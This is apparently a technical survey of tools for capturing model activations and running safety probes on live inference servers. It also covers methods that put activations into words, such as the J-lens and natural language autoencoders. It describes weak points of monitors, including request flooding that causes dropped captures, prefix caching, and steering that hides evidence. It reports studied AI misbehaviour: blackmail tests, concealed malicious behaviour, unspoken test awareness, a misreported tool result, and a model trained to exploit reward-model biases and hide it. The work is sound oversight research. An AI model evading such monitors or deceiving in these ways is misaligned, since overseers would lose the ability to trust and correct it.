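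Yu and colleagues got much worse results with version 0 of the plug-in. Even at one request per second, the wait for the first token was 10 to 15 times longer than normal. They were saving the residual vectors of every layer, and each hook paused the model while copying data to the CPU. Ko and Chen's injection check read far less data. Version 1, from November 2026, keeps CUDA graphs on by default, so neither result is a good guide to its performance. Ko and colleagues describe its overhead during decode as small, but still advise developers to hook as little as possible.

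The separation between reading activations and changing them matters when an operator wants to do both. Zhang and colleagues point out that steering a model could hide the evidence that a monitor relies on. Operators should therefore record whether the monitor reads activations from before or after steering.

IBM also promotes the plug-in as a debugging tool. In an interview with IBM Think, one of its developers imagined a bank whose customised model occasionally confuses the bank's product with a rival's. The bank would upload the wrong answers, and the tool would find the connections that seem to cause the error and apply a fix. None of the use cases that Ko and colleagues list includes this kind of automatic diagnosis. A developer would still have to use a method such as activation patching to work out which activations to examine.

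### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built its plug-in for research on very large open models. Other researchers had found signs that GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) and Kimi K2.5 (about one trillion) recognised or gamed evaluations, but hadn't found the same behaviour in smaller models. Existing tools were too slow for models of this size or couldn't run them at all.

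*vLLM-Lens* reads vLLM's records of where each request's tokens begin and end, and applies a hook only to the relevant rows. It compresses the captured activations without loss, stores them in CPU memory and returns them with the model's answer. When several GPUs share each layer's work, they all end up with the same residual vectors, so the plug-in captures them from only one GPU. Steering has to run on every GPU because it changes the calculation.

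To test vLLM-Lens's speed, its makers generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older Meta model, and captured one layer of the residual stream at every token. vLLM-Lens was 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight, and 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's software. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without capture.

Much of this advantage comes from vLLM itself, which the makers say is roughly ten times faster than Hugging Face's software, so the 20% figure is more relevant to people who already use vLLM. Even that figure may not apply to a server handling few requests. According to *ProbeX*, vLLM-Lens requires eager mode, which slows generation most when few requests are running. Generating 1,000 answers at once spreads the time spent launching each GPU routine over many tokens.

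The developers of vLLM-Lens note that they tuned it on the same computing cluster where they ran the comparison, which may have favoured it. A newer version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU in a preliminary test, but was 1.9 times slower on four. The developers didn't test nnsight's remote service.

The plug-in's advantage on large models is clearer. It ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-play conversations in under four and a half minutes, with Kimi K2.5 spread over four machines. But it can read and change only the residual stream, and *vLLM-Lens* recommends nnsight or TransformerLens to researchers who need more flexibility.

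### DMI-Lib

Yu and colleagues designed DMI-Lib to capture many kinds of activation without making the model wait for the CPU. A developer inserts *HookPoints* into the model, including between steps inside a component, where an ordinary forward hook can't reach. Each captured activation then goes through three stages:

1. A GPU operation copies the activation into a reserved area of GPU memory, called the payload ring, and the model carries on.
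2. When the copy is complete, the GPU adds an entry to a second, much smaller ring, giving the data's location and length.
3. A separate CPU thread finds the entry, moves the data to the CPU's memory and adds details such as the request and token positions.

The areas are called rings because DMI-Lib returns to the start when it reaches the end, reusing space the CPU thread has already emptied. The GPU copy is part of the CUDA graph, so replaying the graph repeats the copy. When the team replaced this design with Python callbacks, the overhead of a decode step rose from 5% to 64%.

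In offline tests, the team ran 500 requests through each of three models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. With seven HookPoints per layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4–6.8% to the running time. PyTorch's forward hooks added 34.0–59.8%, and nnsight added 54.1–71.2%. In online tests on vLLM, DMI-Lib's overhead averaged about 6% under moderate load. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, DMI-Lib raised the time per token from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

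These low figures depend on the data leaving the GPU as fast as the hooks produce it. Suppose the hooks produce 20 gigabytes per second and the connection to the CPU can carry 15. The excess fills a 2-gigabyte ring in 0.4 seconds, and doubling the ring's size adds only another 0.4 seconds. Once the ring is full, the model has to wait or the tool has to discard data. When Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 hooks, including full attention maps, and processed only prompts, the overhead reached 575–726%.

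Developers can turn off some hooks before starting or let DMI-Lib skip recording some requests when the ring fills up. In one overload test, skipping requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%. One built-in rule skips the newest requests first so the tool can finish recording older ones. That may be fine for research, but it's risky for a safety monitor, because an attacker could flood the server with requests and send a harmful one while it is overloaded.

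vLLM has also gained its own way to save residual vectors. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's developers, the documented version saves them only for prompt tokens. In a test on Qwen3-4B, DMI-Lib captured about 13 times as much data per token, and it also works during decode. But *DMI*, the project's code page, still calls it a research preview and lists only a few supported model families.

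### Goodfire's pipeline for a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company modified SGLang to collect activations for training a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire captured one layer's residual vectors for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens per second, the capture would have taken about a year.

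Goodfire made the task easier by running the model on finished texts. All the work was then prefill, so Goodfire could do without CUDA graphs with little loss of speed. The model runs on eight GPUs, each of which calculates part of every layer. Goodfire captured the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results, so it didn't have to assemble the pieces.

As in DMI-Lib, the GPU copied each activation to a separate buffer, and CPU threads then moved it out and saved it. The last thread also separated the mixed batches into individual texts and rejoined long prompts that SGLang had processed in pieces. A machine with eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten of them could do the whole job in about six hours. Goodfire then used features from the autoencoder to steer the model's written reasoning while the model ran.

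This pipeline would need changes before it could monitor live answers, because CUDA graphs matter most during decode. Losing a few activations is also a bigger problem for monitoring than for collecting training data. The autoencoder can learn from the rest, but a monitor might miss the one passage it was supposed to catch.

### Undercurrent

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for running probes on live requests. An *inline* probe makes the model wait for its result and can stop the reply. An *asynchronous* probe receives activations through a queue and can only report its results. An operator might use an inline probe to check the end of the prompt and an asynchronous one to monitor the answer.

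To send each activation to the right probe, Undercurrent uses vLLM's schedule to calculate which token is in each row:

row = n(1) + … + n(j − 1) + k

position = c(j) + k

Here n(j) is the number of tokens scheduled for request j in this pass, c(j) is the number already processed, and k runs from 0 to n(j) − 1. Rows and positions both start at 0. A token belongs to the answer if its position is at least the prompt's length.

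Suppose the engine is generating the answer to request A, is starting to process B's five-token prompt, and has just finished processing C's four-token prompt. By the next pass, A is done. The engine processes the rest of B's prompt and generates another token for C.

| Row | First pass | Next pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, position 8 (answer) | B, position 3 (prompt) |
| 1 | B, position 0 (prompt) | B, position 4 (prompt) |
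| 2 | B, position 1 (prompt) | C, position 5 (answer) |
| 3 | B, position 2 (prompt) | – |
| 4 | C, position 4 (answer) | – |

A probe that kept a running score for row 0 would add B's tokens to A's score. Zhang and colleagues tested this mistake in their own monitoring system, LMSM, by storing scores per row instead of per request and not clearing them when a new request arrived. With ordinary batching and no attack, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed for one type of monitor, and the system released 878 responses that it should have refused.

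vLLM also can't stop a reply immediately. It schedules a whole pass before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model writes at least one more token. A slow inline probe delays every request in the batch. Khatri lets developers set a time limit and choose whether the reply continues or stops when the probe exceeds it. LMSM is stricter and holds back the whole response until the checks are complete, so users can't read the answer as the model writes it. It runs its probes on the GPU and keeps at least 96% of vLLM's normal throughput.

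Asynchronous probes avoid these delays but can fall behind. Khatri tested this with GPT-2 on a laptop, using a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to produce a token. The queue held up to four activations. The table shows the results for three ways of handling a full queue.

| When the queue is full | Median time to finish a reply | Activations checked | Activations dropped |
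|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest | 2.67 s | 479 | 529 |
| Drop the newest | 2.69 s | 503 | 505 |
| Make the model wait | 5.96 s | 1,008 | 0 |

A reply took 2.96 seconds without a probe, so dropping activations didn't slow the model. But the probe missed about half of the activations, so an operator who sees no alarm would need to know how many tokens it skipped. Undercurrent counts the drops, so a service could treat a reply with many drops as unchecked.

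Khatri has not measured Undercurrent's overhead on a GPU. On the laptop, the difference between runs with and without probes was too small to distinguish from normal variation. Eight small neural-network probes running inline took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of GPT-2's 47-millisecond step. The same 1.28 milliseconds would be 18% of the 7-millisecond step that Yu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B, not counting the time to copy activations to the CPU. Undercurrent also requires eager mode in vLLM, which would probably slow generation more than the probes would. Khatri describes the vLLM version as experimental.

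### Reading the wrong array

Even a tool that assigns every row correctly can read the wrong numbers. In Hugging Face's software, a hook on a layer normally receives the complete residual stream. vLLM's version of Llama saves time by leaving each layer's last addition to the next layer, which combines it with normalisation. Each layer therefore returns two arrays, `hidden_states` and `residual`. Despite its name, `hidden_states` contains only the output of the MLP block, so a hook that takes only this first array misses everything that earlier parts of the model added to the stream.

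For example, if the residual array is (10, 0) and the MLP output is (0.5, 1), the correct vector is their sum, (10.5, 1). The naive hook reads only (0.5, 1), a relative error of about 95%. The array it reads has the expected size and contains plausible numbers, so nothing crashes. A probe trained on Hugging Face activations would still produce scores, but they would mean very little.

Undercurrent adds the two arrays and saves the sum separately, because vLLM later overwrites both. It stops with an error if a layer returns a format it doesn't recognise. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, also uses the sum. The numbering can still cause mistakes. According to *ProbeX*, the sum at layer L matches entry L + 1 in Hugging Face's list.

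To catch such errors, Khatri runs the same model in both programs and compares the captured vectors. The test uses two tiny models with random weights, one that returns a pair of arrays and one that returns a single array. At the first and last layers, the relative error must not exceed 0.001 for any token. Reading only the MLP output would produce an error of around 1, which the test should easily catch. The test runs in 32-bit precision, which keeps rounding errors small.

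The test doesn't check the copy of the model that a company deploys, which may use fewer bits. A probe trained on the original may work less well on that copy. *ProbeX* found that several common 8-bit and 4-bit formats did no harm, but a crude 4-bit method lowered the AUROC of a probe for private information by 0.23. Developers should repeat the comparison on the deployed copy and also check the probe's scores on labelled examples.

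Capture can also stop working later without anyone noticing, for instance if an engine replays a graph that lacks the copying step. A monitor might then read old activations left in memory. LMSM guards against this by writing the current step number alongside each activation and refusing the request if that number is out of date. When Zhang and colleagues removed the capture code after startup and sent 384 requests, the system refused them all.

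### When observation changes the output

Reading an activation sometimes changes the model's answer. Engines often combine several operations and keep the intermediate values in 32-bit precision. A hook between those operations forces the engine to store the values in memory, usually in a 16-bit format. In bf16, 1.003 becomes 1, and the rest of the calculation uses the rounded number.

Yu and colleagues tested which hooks cause such changes, using Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM. In 32-bit precision, the output stayed bit-for-bit identical with hooks on everything except the attention weights, which were inaccessible. In bf16, hooks on queries and keys changed the output, but hooks on token numbers, values, head outputs, MLP activations and logits did not.

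Such changes are usually tiny but can occasionally alter the answer. Running the same batch with and without the hooks and comparing the logits is a sensible precaution. Blum and colleagues report that their system's outputs matched plain vLLM's token for token when the system only read activations.

A monitor can reach different decisions on the same prompt even when the hook changes nothing, because the other requests in a batch affect rounding. Zhang and colleagues submitted each prompt twice, and their probe-based monitors reached different decisions for 0.8–6.3% of the pairs. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which is slower, all 5,964 pairs matched. An operator who can't accept the slower mode could send borderline cases for a second check.

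### What prefix caching hides

When a server uses prefix caching, a tool can't record activations for the reused part of a prompt, so a probe meant to average its scores over the whole prompt averages only those from the new part. *ProbeX* tested a workload where many requests began with the same text, and monitors that needed tokens from inside the prompt missed 94.4% of those tokens. Making the server recompute everything reduced throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

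A server can always capture activations at the last token of the prompt, because it computes that token afresh for every request. LMSM reads the prompt there for this reason. But McKenzie and colleagues got consistently poor results when they used last-token probes to detect high-stakes conversations. A server could perhaps store the probe's running total with the cached text and continue from there, but it would have to recalculate the total whenever someone changed the probe.

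### The privacy of stored activations

Activations computed from users' messages can reveal what those messages said. The clearest case is the residual stream before the first layer, where each vector in a standard transformer is a row of the embedding matrix. Anyone who has an open model's weights can find the matching row and recover the token. Later layers don't allow such a simple lookup, but their activations may still reveal what a user wrote.

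Sometimes no lookup is necessary to recover the text. vLLM's built-in feature saves token IDs in the same file as the residual vectors, according to ProjectDMX, and DMI-Lib's fullest setting captures them too. Anyone with the model's tokeniser can turn these IDs back into text. A company that deletes its chat logs after 30 days but keeps such files still has the conversations.

A probe's score can also be sensitive, because it might suggest that a user is ill or planning a crime, even if the user never said so and the score is wrong. Khatri advises operators to tell users what they monitor and to keep the data only as long as they need it. He discourages using the library for covert surveillance or to infer sensitive personal traits. By default, Undercurrent logs an activation's size and number format instead of its contents. It also removes prompt text from reports it sends to other services.

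Keeping only scores is safer for users and takes much less space, but it makes errors harder to investigate. If a probe raises a false alarm, a developer may need the original activations to find out why. Someone who trains a better probe may also need them to search old conversations for attacks the first one missed. Operators could keep activations only for flagged requests and a small random sample, with the same access rules and deletion dates as the text.

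## Putting activations into words, 2024–2026

A probe scores one property that its developer chose in advance, so it is little help when a model has done something strange and nobody knows what to look for. Since 2024, researchers have developed several ways to turn an activation into words. The most fluent of these tools produce whole paragraphs, parts of which are false.

### Asking a model about an activation

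A language model can sometimes describe an activation from another run. In Patchscopes, a 2024 method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, a developer saves an activation, inserts it into a run on a prompt such as "Tell me about x" in place of the "x", and reads the continuation. The method uses activation patching to get a description rather than to test cause and effect. It needs no extra training, but a model's ordinary training doesn't prepare it to receive a vector from its own middle layers in place of a word.

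*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to do this works much better. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers take the training examples from conversations whose background they know. For instance, an early message asks an assistant to bring quantum mechanics into its next reply. The oracle receives an activation from later in the conversation and must answer a question about how the assistant engages the user.

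The question itself can distort an oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. When they asked one why an assistant had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. Their simple training recipe probably made both problems worse. A more basic limit is that researchers can train oracles only on cases where they already know the right answer.

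### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens needs neither questions nor labelled answers, but it reads an early vector as if the later layers would add nothing. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which measures what the later layers usually do. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each number of the last layer's vector when one number in an earlier vector changes slightly:

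J(l) = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of [ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) ]

p(l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) · h(l)))

The activation is at position t, and t′ is t or any later position. The team averaged over 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary training text. If J(l) were the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the second formula would be the logit lens.

The toy model that chose between "Paris" and "London" shows the difference. Take the version with a third number, invisible to the logit lens, that records that the text is about France. If the residual vector after layer 1 is (0.2, 1.0, 1.0), the logit lens puts "London" first. Now suppose that for each unit of the third number, layer 2 adds 2.0 to the first number and −0.5 to the second. The Jacobian is then

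| | From 1st number | From 2nd number | From 3rd number |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1st number | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| To 2nd number | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To 3rd number | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the vector gives (2.2, 0.5, 1.0), and "Paris" comes first.

Transformer layers are nonlinear, so the derivatives differ from prompt to prompt. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes an activation's general effect on the model's output with its effects specific to that prompt. For example, an activation for France might make "Paris" more likely in a question about capitals and "French" more likely in a question about languages. Averaging Jacobians over many prompts dilutes effects that belong to one kind of question and keeps those that recur across contexts, such as making "France" itself more likely.

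The lens also benefits from including later positions. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model typically retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an interpretability researcher to write, uses this example to explain the lens's advantage. Versions that used only the current position scored just slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests, although the team still found their readings better in the earlier layers.

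Anthropic's team found that the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction, tended to show the answer instead of the unspoken intermediate step the model was working through. To find such steps, they preferred even the plain logit lens, which agrees closely with the J-lens in the last several layers.

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. Many models split numbers into digits, for example, so they have no token for twenty-two. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and in the last few layers they switch to showing the next token. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be built from a few lens directions, typically at most 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, so most of what a model computes lies outside the J-space.

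### Reading a silent calculation

Anthropic's examples include a model detecting a bug in code it had been asked to read and identifying a protein's function from its raw sequence. In one of the easiest examples to follow, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. They applied the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly", where neither the preceding text nor the next token has anything to do with arithmetic.

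| Depth in the model | Words near the top of the lens |
|---|---|
| Earlier layers | "arithmetic", "math" |
| Later layers | "nine" |
| Later still | "seven", with "answer" and "equals" nearby |
| Final layers | "edly", the next token |

The words follow the order of the calculation, first the type of task, then 3², then the result. In similar trials without an instruction to think about something, the target concept almost never appeared in the lens. Telling the model to ignore the concept made it appear more often, and telling the model to think about it made it appear more often still.

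Most investigations start without a target word. The reviewer was very impressed by the prompt-injection case described at the start of this report and had not thought of that explanation on first reading the prompt. But somebody has to find the revealing words, and listing ten words for each token at each of 25 layers produces 250,000 words for a 1,000-token text. The reviewer suggests having a language model search them for anything suspicious.

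### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether lens directions affect behaviour, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged. If the two directions were the first two axes, this would change (3, 0.5, 2) to (0.5, 3, 2). After the swap, Claude answered "Rugby".

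The method partly guarantees this result, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. A harder test compared these directions with others that carry the same concept. The researchers recorded Claude's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, scaled both to the same length, and repeated the swap with each part across 14 categories.

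| Directions used for the swap | Swapped-in word reached the model's top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| Part of the concept vector outside it | 5% |

The part inside the J-space held only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance but had nearly all the effect on the answer. The part outside the J-space had no effect when the team stopped it from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

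Content outside the J-space can still have effects that the model doesn't report. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes splitting concept vectors in the same way on Llama-70B and injecting each part. The model denied noticing the part outside the J-space, but Viswanath found that it still had causal effects. A harmless-looking list of words is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing nothing else.

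*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* finds the tests of multi-step reasoning more convincing than the sport example. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to work out "France", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for an intermediate concept like this changed the final answer. In the middle layers of Claude, this worked much better than swapping the answer's own direction. That supports a separate intermediate step, because the two swaps should work about equally well if "France" and "Paris" merely share a general direction for French things. The two swaps did work about equally well on some prompts for a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so a shared direction may explain the results there.

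When the Anthropic team removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" during a safety test, Claude sometimes showed malicious behaviour it had otherwise concealed. The team interprets this to mean that Claude no longer represented the situation as a test. The reviewer points out that the edit also makes Claude less likely to write those words, and that their absence from the text could change what it writes next. The reviewer still expects that removing the concept itself had some effect, because Claude had also refrained from blackmail in runs where it never mentioned a test.

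### Refinements and open models

Fitting a J-lens takes little data or compute. According to the same review, ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000, and fitting a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four prompts took about an hour on eight GPUs. Neuronpedia provides ready-made lenses for open models through its download page, *Jacobian Lens*.

The reviewer reproduced several of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. After ambiguous lines, such as one that might be prose or verse, the lens often showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence". Suppressing the directions for these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. The lens could not have shown "what does it mean" in English, because an English vocabulary has no single token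 for that phrase. The reviewer calls these results preliminary.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, tried the J-lens on a much smaller model, the smallest GPT-2, where it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. One test measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token, which isn't the J-lens's purpose, but the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead. It was fitted on only 30 to 150 texts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Neither test measured whether the J-lens could find intermediate concepts that the model doesn't output.

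That experiment also points to a weakness in the averaging. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the J-lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, still far worse than the logit lens. Attention sinks and massive activations occur at the first tokens, so derivatives there may be a poor guide to the rest of the text. The reviewer's team skipped the first four tokens for a similar reason.

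The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, deals with noisy positions more systematically. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines them:

J⁺⁺(l) = Σ w(c) · J(l, c)

Here c is a cluster and w(c) is a learned weight. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words and uses a technique from another variant, the R-lens. As *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* explains, the R-lens runs the model normally but calculates the derivatives with RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used on neurons, which gives cleaner readings in early layers. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

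With so many variants, researchers need a common test. A guide to the whole family, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses that try to read these intermediate concepts. Next-token prediction, the test used in the GPT-2 comparison, doesn't measure how well a lens reads them. In that comparison, a lens could also score well by listing commas and other common tokens whatever the text. One apparently successful version produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts.

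A lens direction can also be used as a steering vector. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) built steering vectors for Qwen3-1.7B from a few words related to the desired behaviour. The vectors worked well for writing in capital letters but poorly for complex behaviours that a few words can't capture.

### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words doesn't show how the words are related. If a lens lists "user", "Russian" and "English", the user might be a Russian speaker writing in English or an English speaker asking about Russian. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which generate a few short paragraphs about each activation.

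An NLA consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* is a copy of the model under study. It receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The *reconstructor* is a copy of the same model's lower layers. It receives only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average rebuilding error:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's result. The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained:

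FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the squared difference between activations and h̄ is 0.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing h̄ would give an FVE of 0.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those from which the reconstructor rebuilds the activation with less error. If the activation comes from a poem about a rabbit, "a children's rhyme about an animal" should lead to a smaller error than "a clause in a contract", so descriptions like the first become more common without anyone having to label the activation.

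But the loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, after reading passages of text, of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, and the joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

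The two models could also have developed a private code that hid information in ordinary-looking sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

NLAs need far more compute than lenses. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation takes five million tokens. The team considers this impractical for longer conversations and examines selected passages instead.

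### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the NLA descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian started before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language Claude later used and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

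This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Proving that these examples caused the fault would require retraining the model without them, but the descriptions had given the researchers a specific mistake to look for.

In another case, the researchers gave Claude an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. Claude misreported the tool's result as 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while Claude was reading the problem. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but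 only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers took this as a sign that Claude had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the descriptions at the line break mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and rebuilt both versions. They then added the difference to Claude's activation:

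h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where Δ is the edited reconstruction minus the original one and α sets the strength. Claude then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd phrases.

Inserting "mouse" might just make that word more likely, so the researchers ran a second experiment that didn't name the desired output. They asked Claude for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered with the difference between the two versions. This made Claude give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, which is better evidence that the description captured something Claude was using. But the original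 behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers can usually tell that a model has recognised a safety test only when it writes that it suspects one. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude chose not to blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test, but the NLA produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

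To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and described their activations. They counted a conversation as test-aware if a language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. The model's judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. But a single false positive among the 50 can mislabel a whole conversation, so even a low error rate per description can produce many wrong labels. Probes that raise an alarm on any single token have the same problem.

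To estimate the rate of false positives, the researchers compared tests with real use. They found signs of test awareness in two of 50 internal coding conversations (4%), both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

Nobody can directly observe what a model represents about its situation, so the team also changed things that should affect that representation. Adding a steering vector for being tested raised measured awareness on all six tests tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests often lowered measured awareness and never raised it, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one rewrite, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab.

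These results support using the measure to compare tests, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean that Claude recognised the test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in Claude's own writing, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. Even the descriptions for tokens right next to a written suspicion often didn't mention it.

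### An auditing benchmark

Because nobody knew the true explanations in the audit cases beforehand, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a model with a known hidden motive. Other Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

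An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to explain Haiku's odd behaviour. To succeed, it had to discover that Haiku was exploiting known biases of reward models. Noticing the unexpected chocolate in Haiku's recipes didn't count. Agents with an NLA could succeed without searching any of Haiku's training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw the chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that linked it to "known reward model biases". The NLA was trained only on generic text, but it started as a copy of Haiku's weights, which contained this knowledge.

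NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text didn't reliably help in either setting. Their features represented individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. When agents could search only the early training texts, they found the fake Oxford documents almost immediately and gained nothing from an NLA. Agents with NLAs also didn't find significantly more individual biases.

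Some of the team's choices may have affected the result. The team read activations from a layer just before the middle of Haiku, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in the team's other evaluations, mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor without the earlier research might have chosen the wrong layer. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. It considered the old rule unfair, but the change favours tools that provide such evidence.

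The J-lens may do part of this work with fewer resources. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, auditing agents with a J-lens did somewhat better than those with sparse autoencoders. They did about as well as those with NLAs in some settings, but much worse on language switching and reward hacking. The reviewer wasn't sure the explanations used as correct answers in these case studies were right, because those explanations relied on NLAs.

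### How much of a description is invented

An NLA generated a false claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the royal annals of the Joseon dynasty. Another description, for the rabbit couplet, included a quoted line of verse that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions *confabulations* and found them at a substantial rate.

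The researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check each claim the NLA made about the text. Haiku was generally reliable but made some mistakes. The NLA's claims about the general theme were right more often than its claims about names, and its false claims were usually related to the subject. The proportion of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout the NLA's training, even though the FVE improved.

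The training objective helps explain why false details survive. A reference to the wrong book about Korean history still points the reconstructor to Korean history, so it can reduce the reconstruction error. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, the error increased most, on average, for true claims, less for false claims related to the subject, and least for unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

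Repetition was a more useful sign. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text, and true claims were more likely than false ones to appear in several of the descriptions. Suppose that half of all claims are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones recur. Then 75% of recurring claims are true. However, neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so a misreading can also recur, and ten similar descriptions are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

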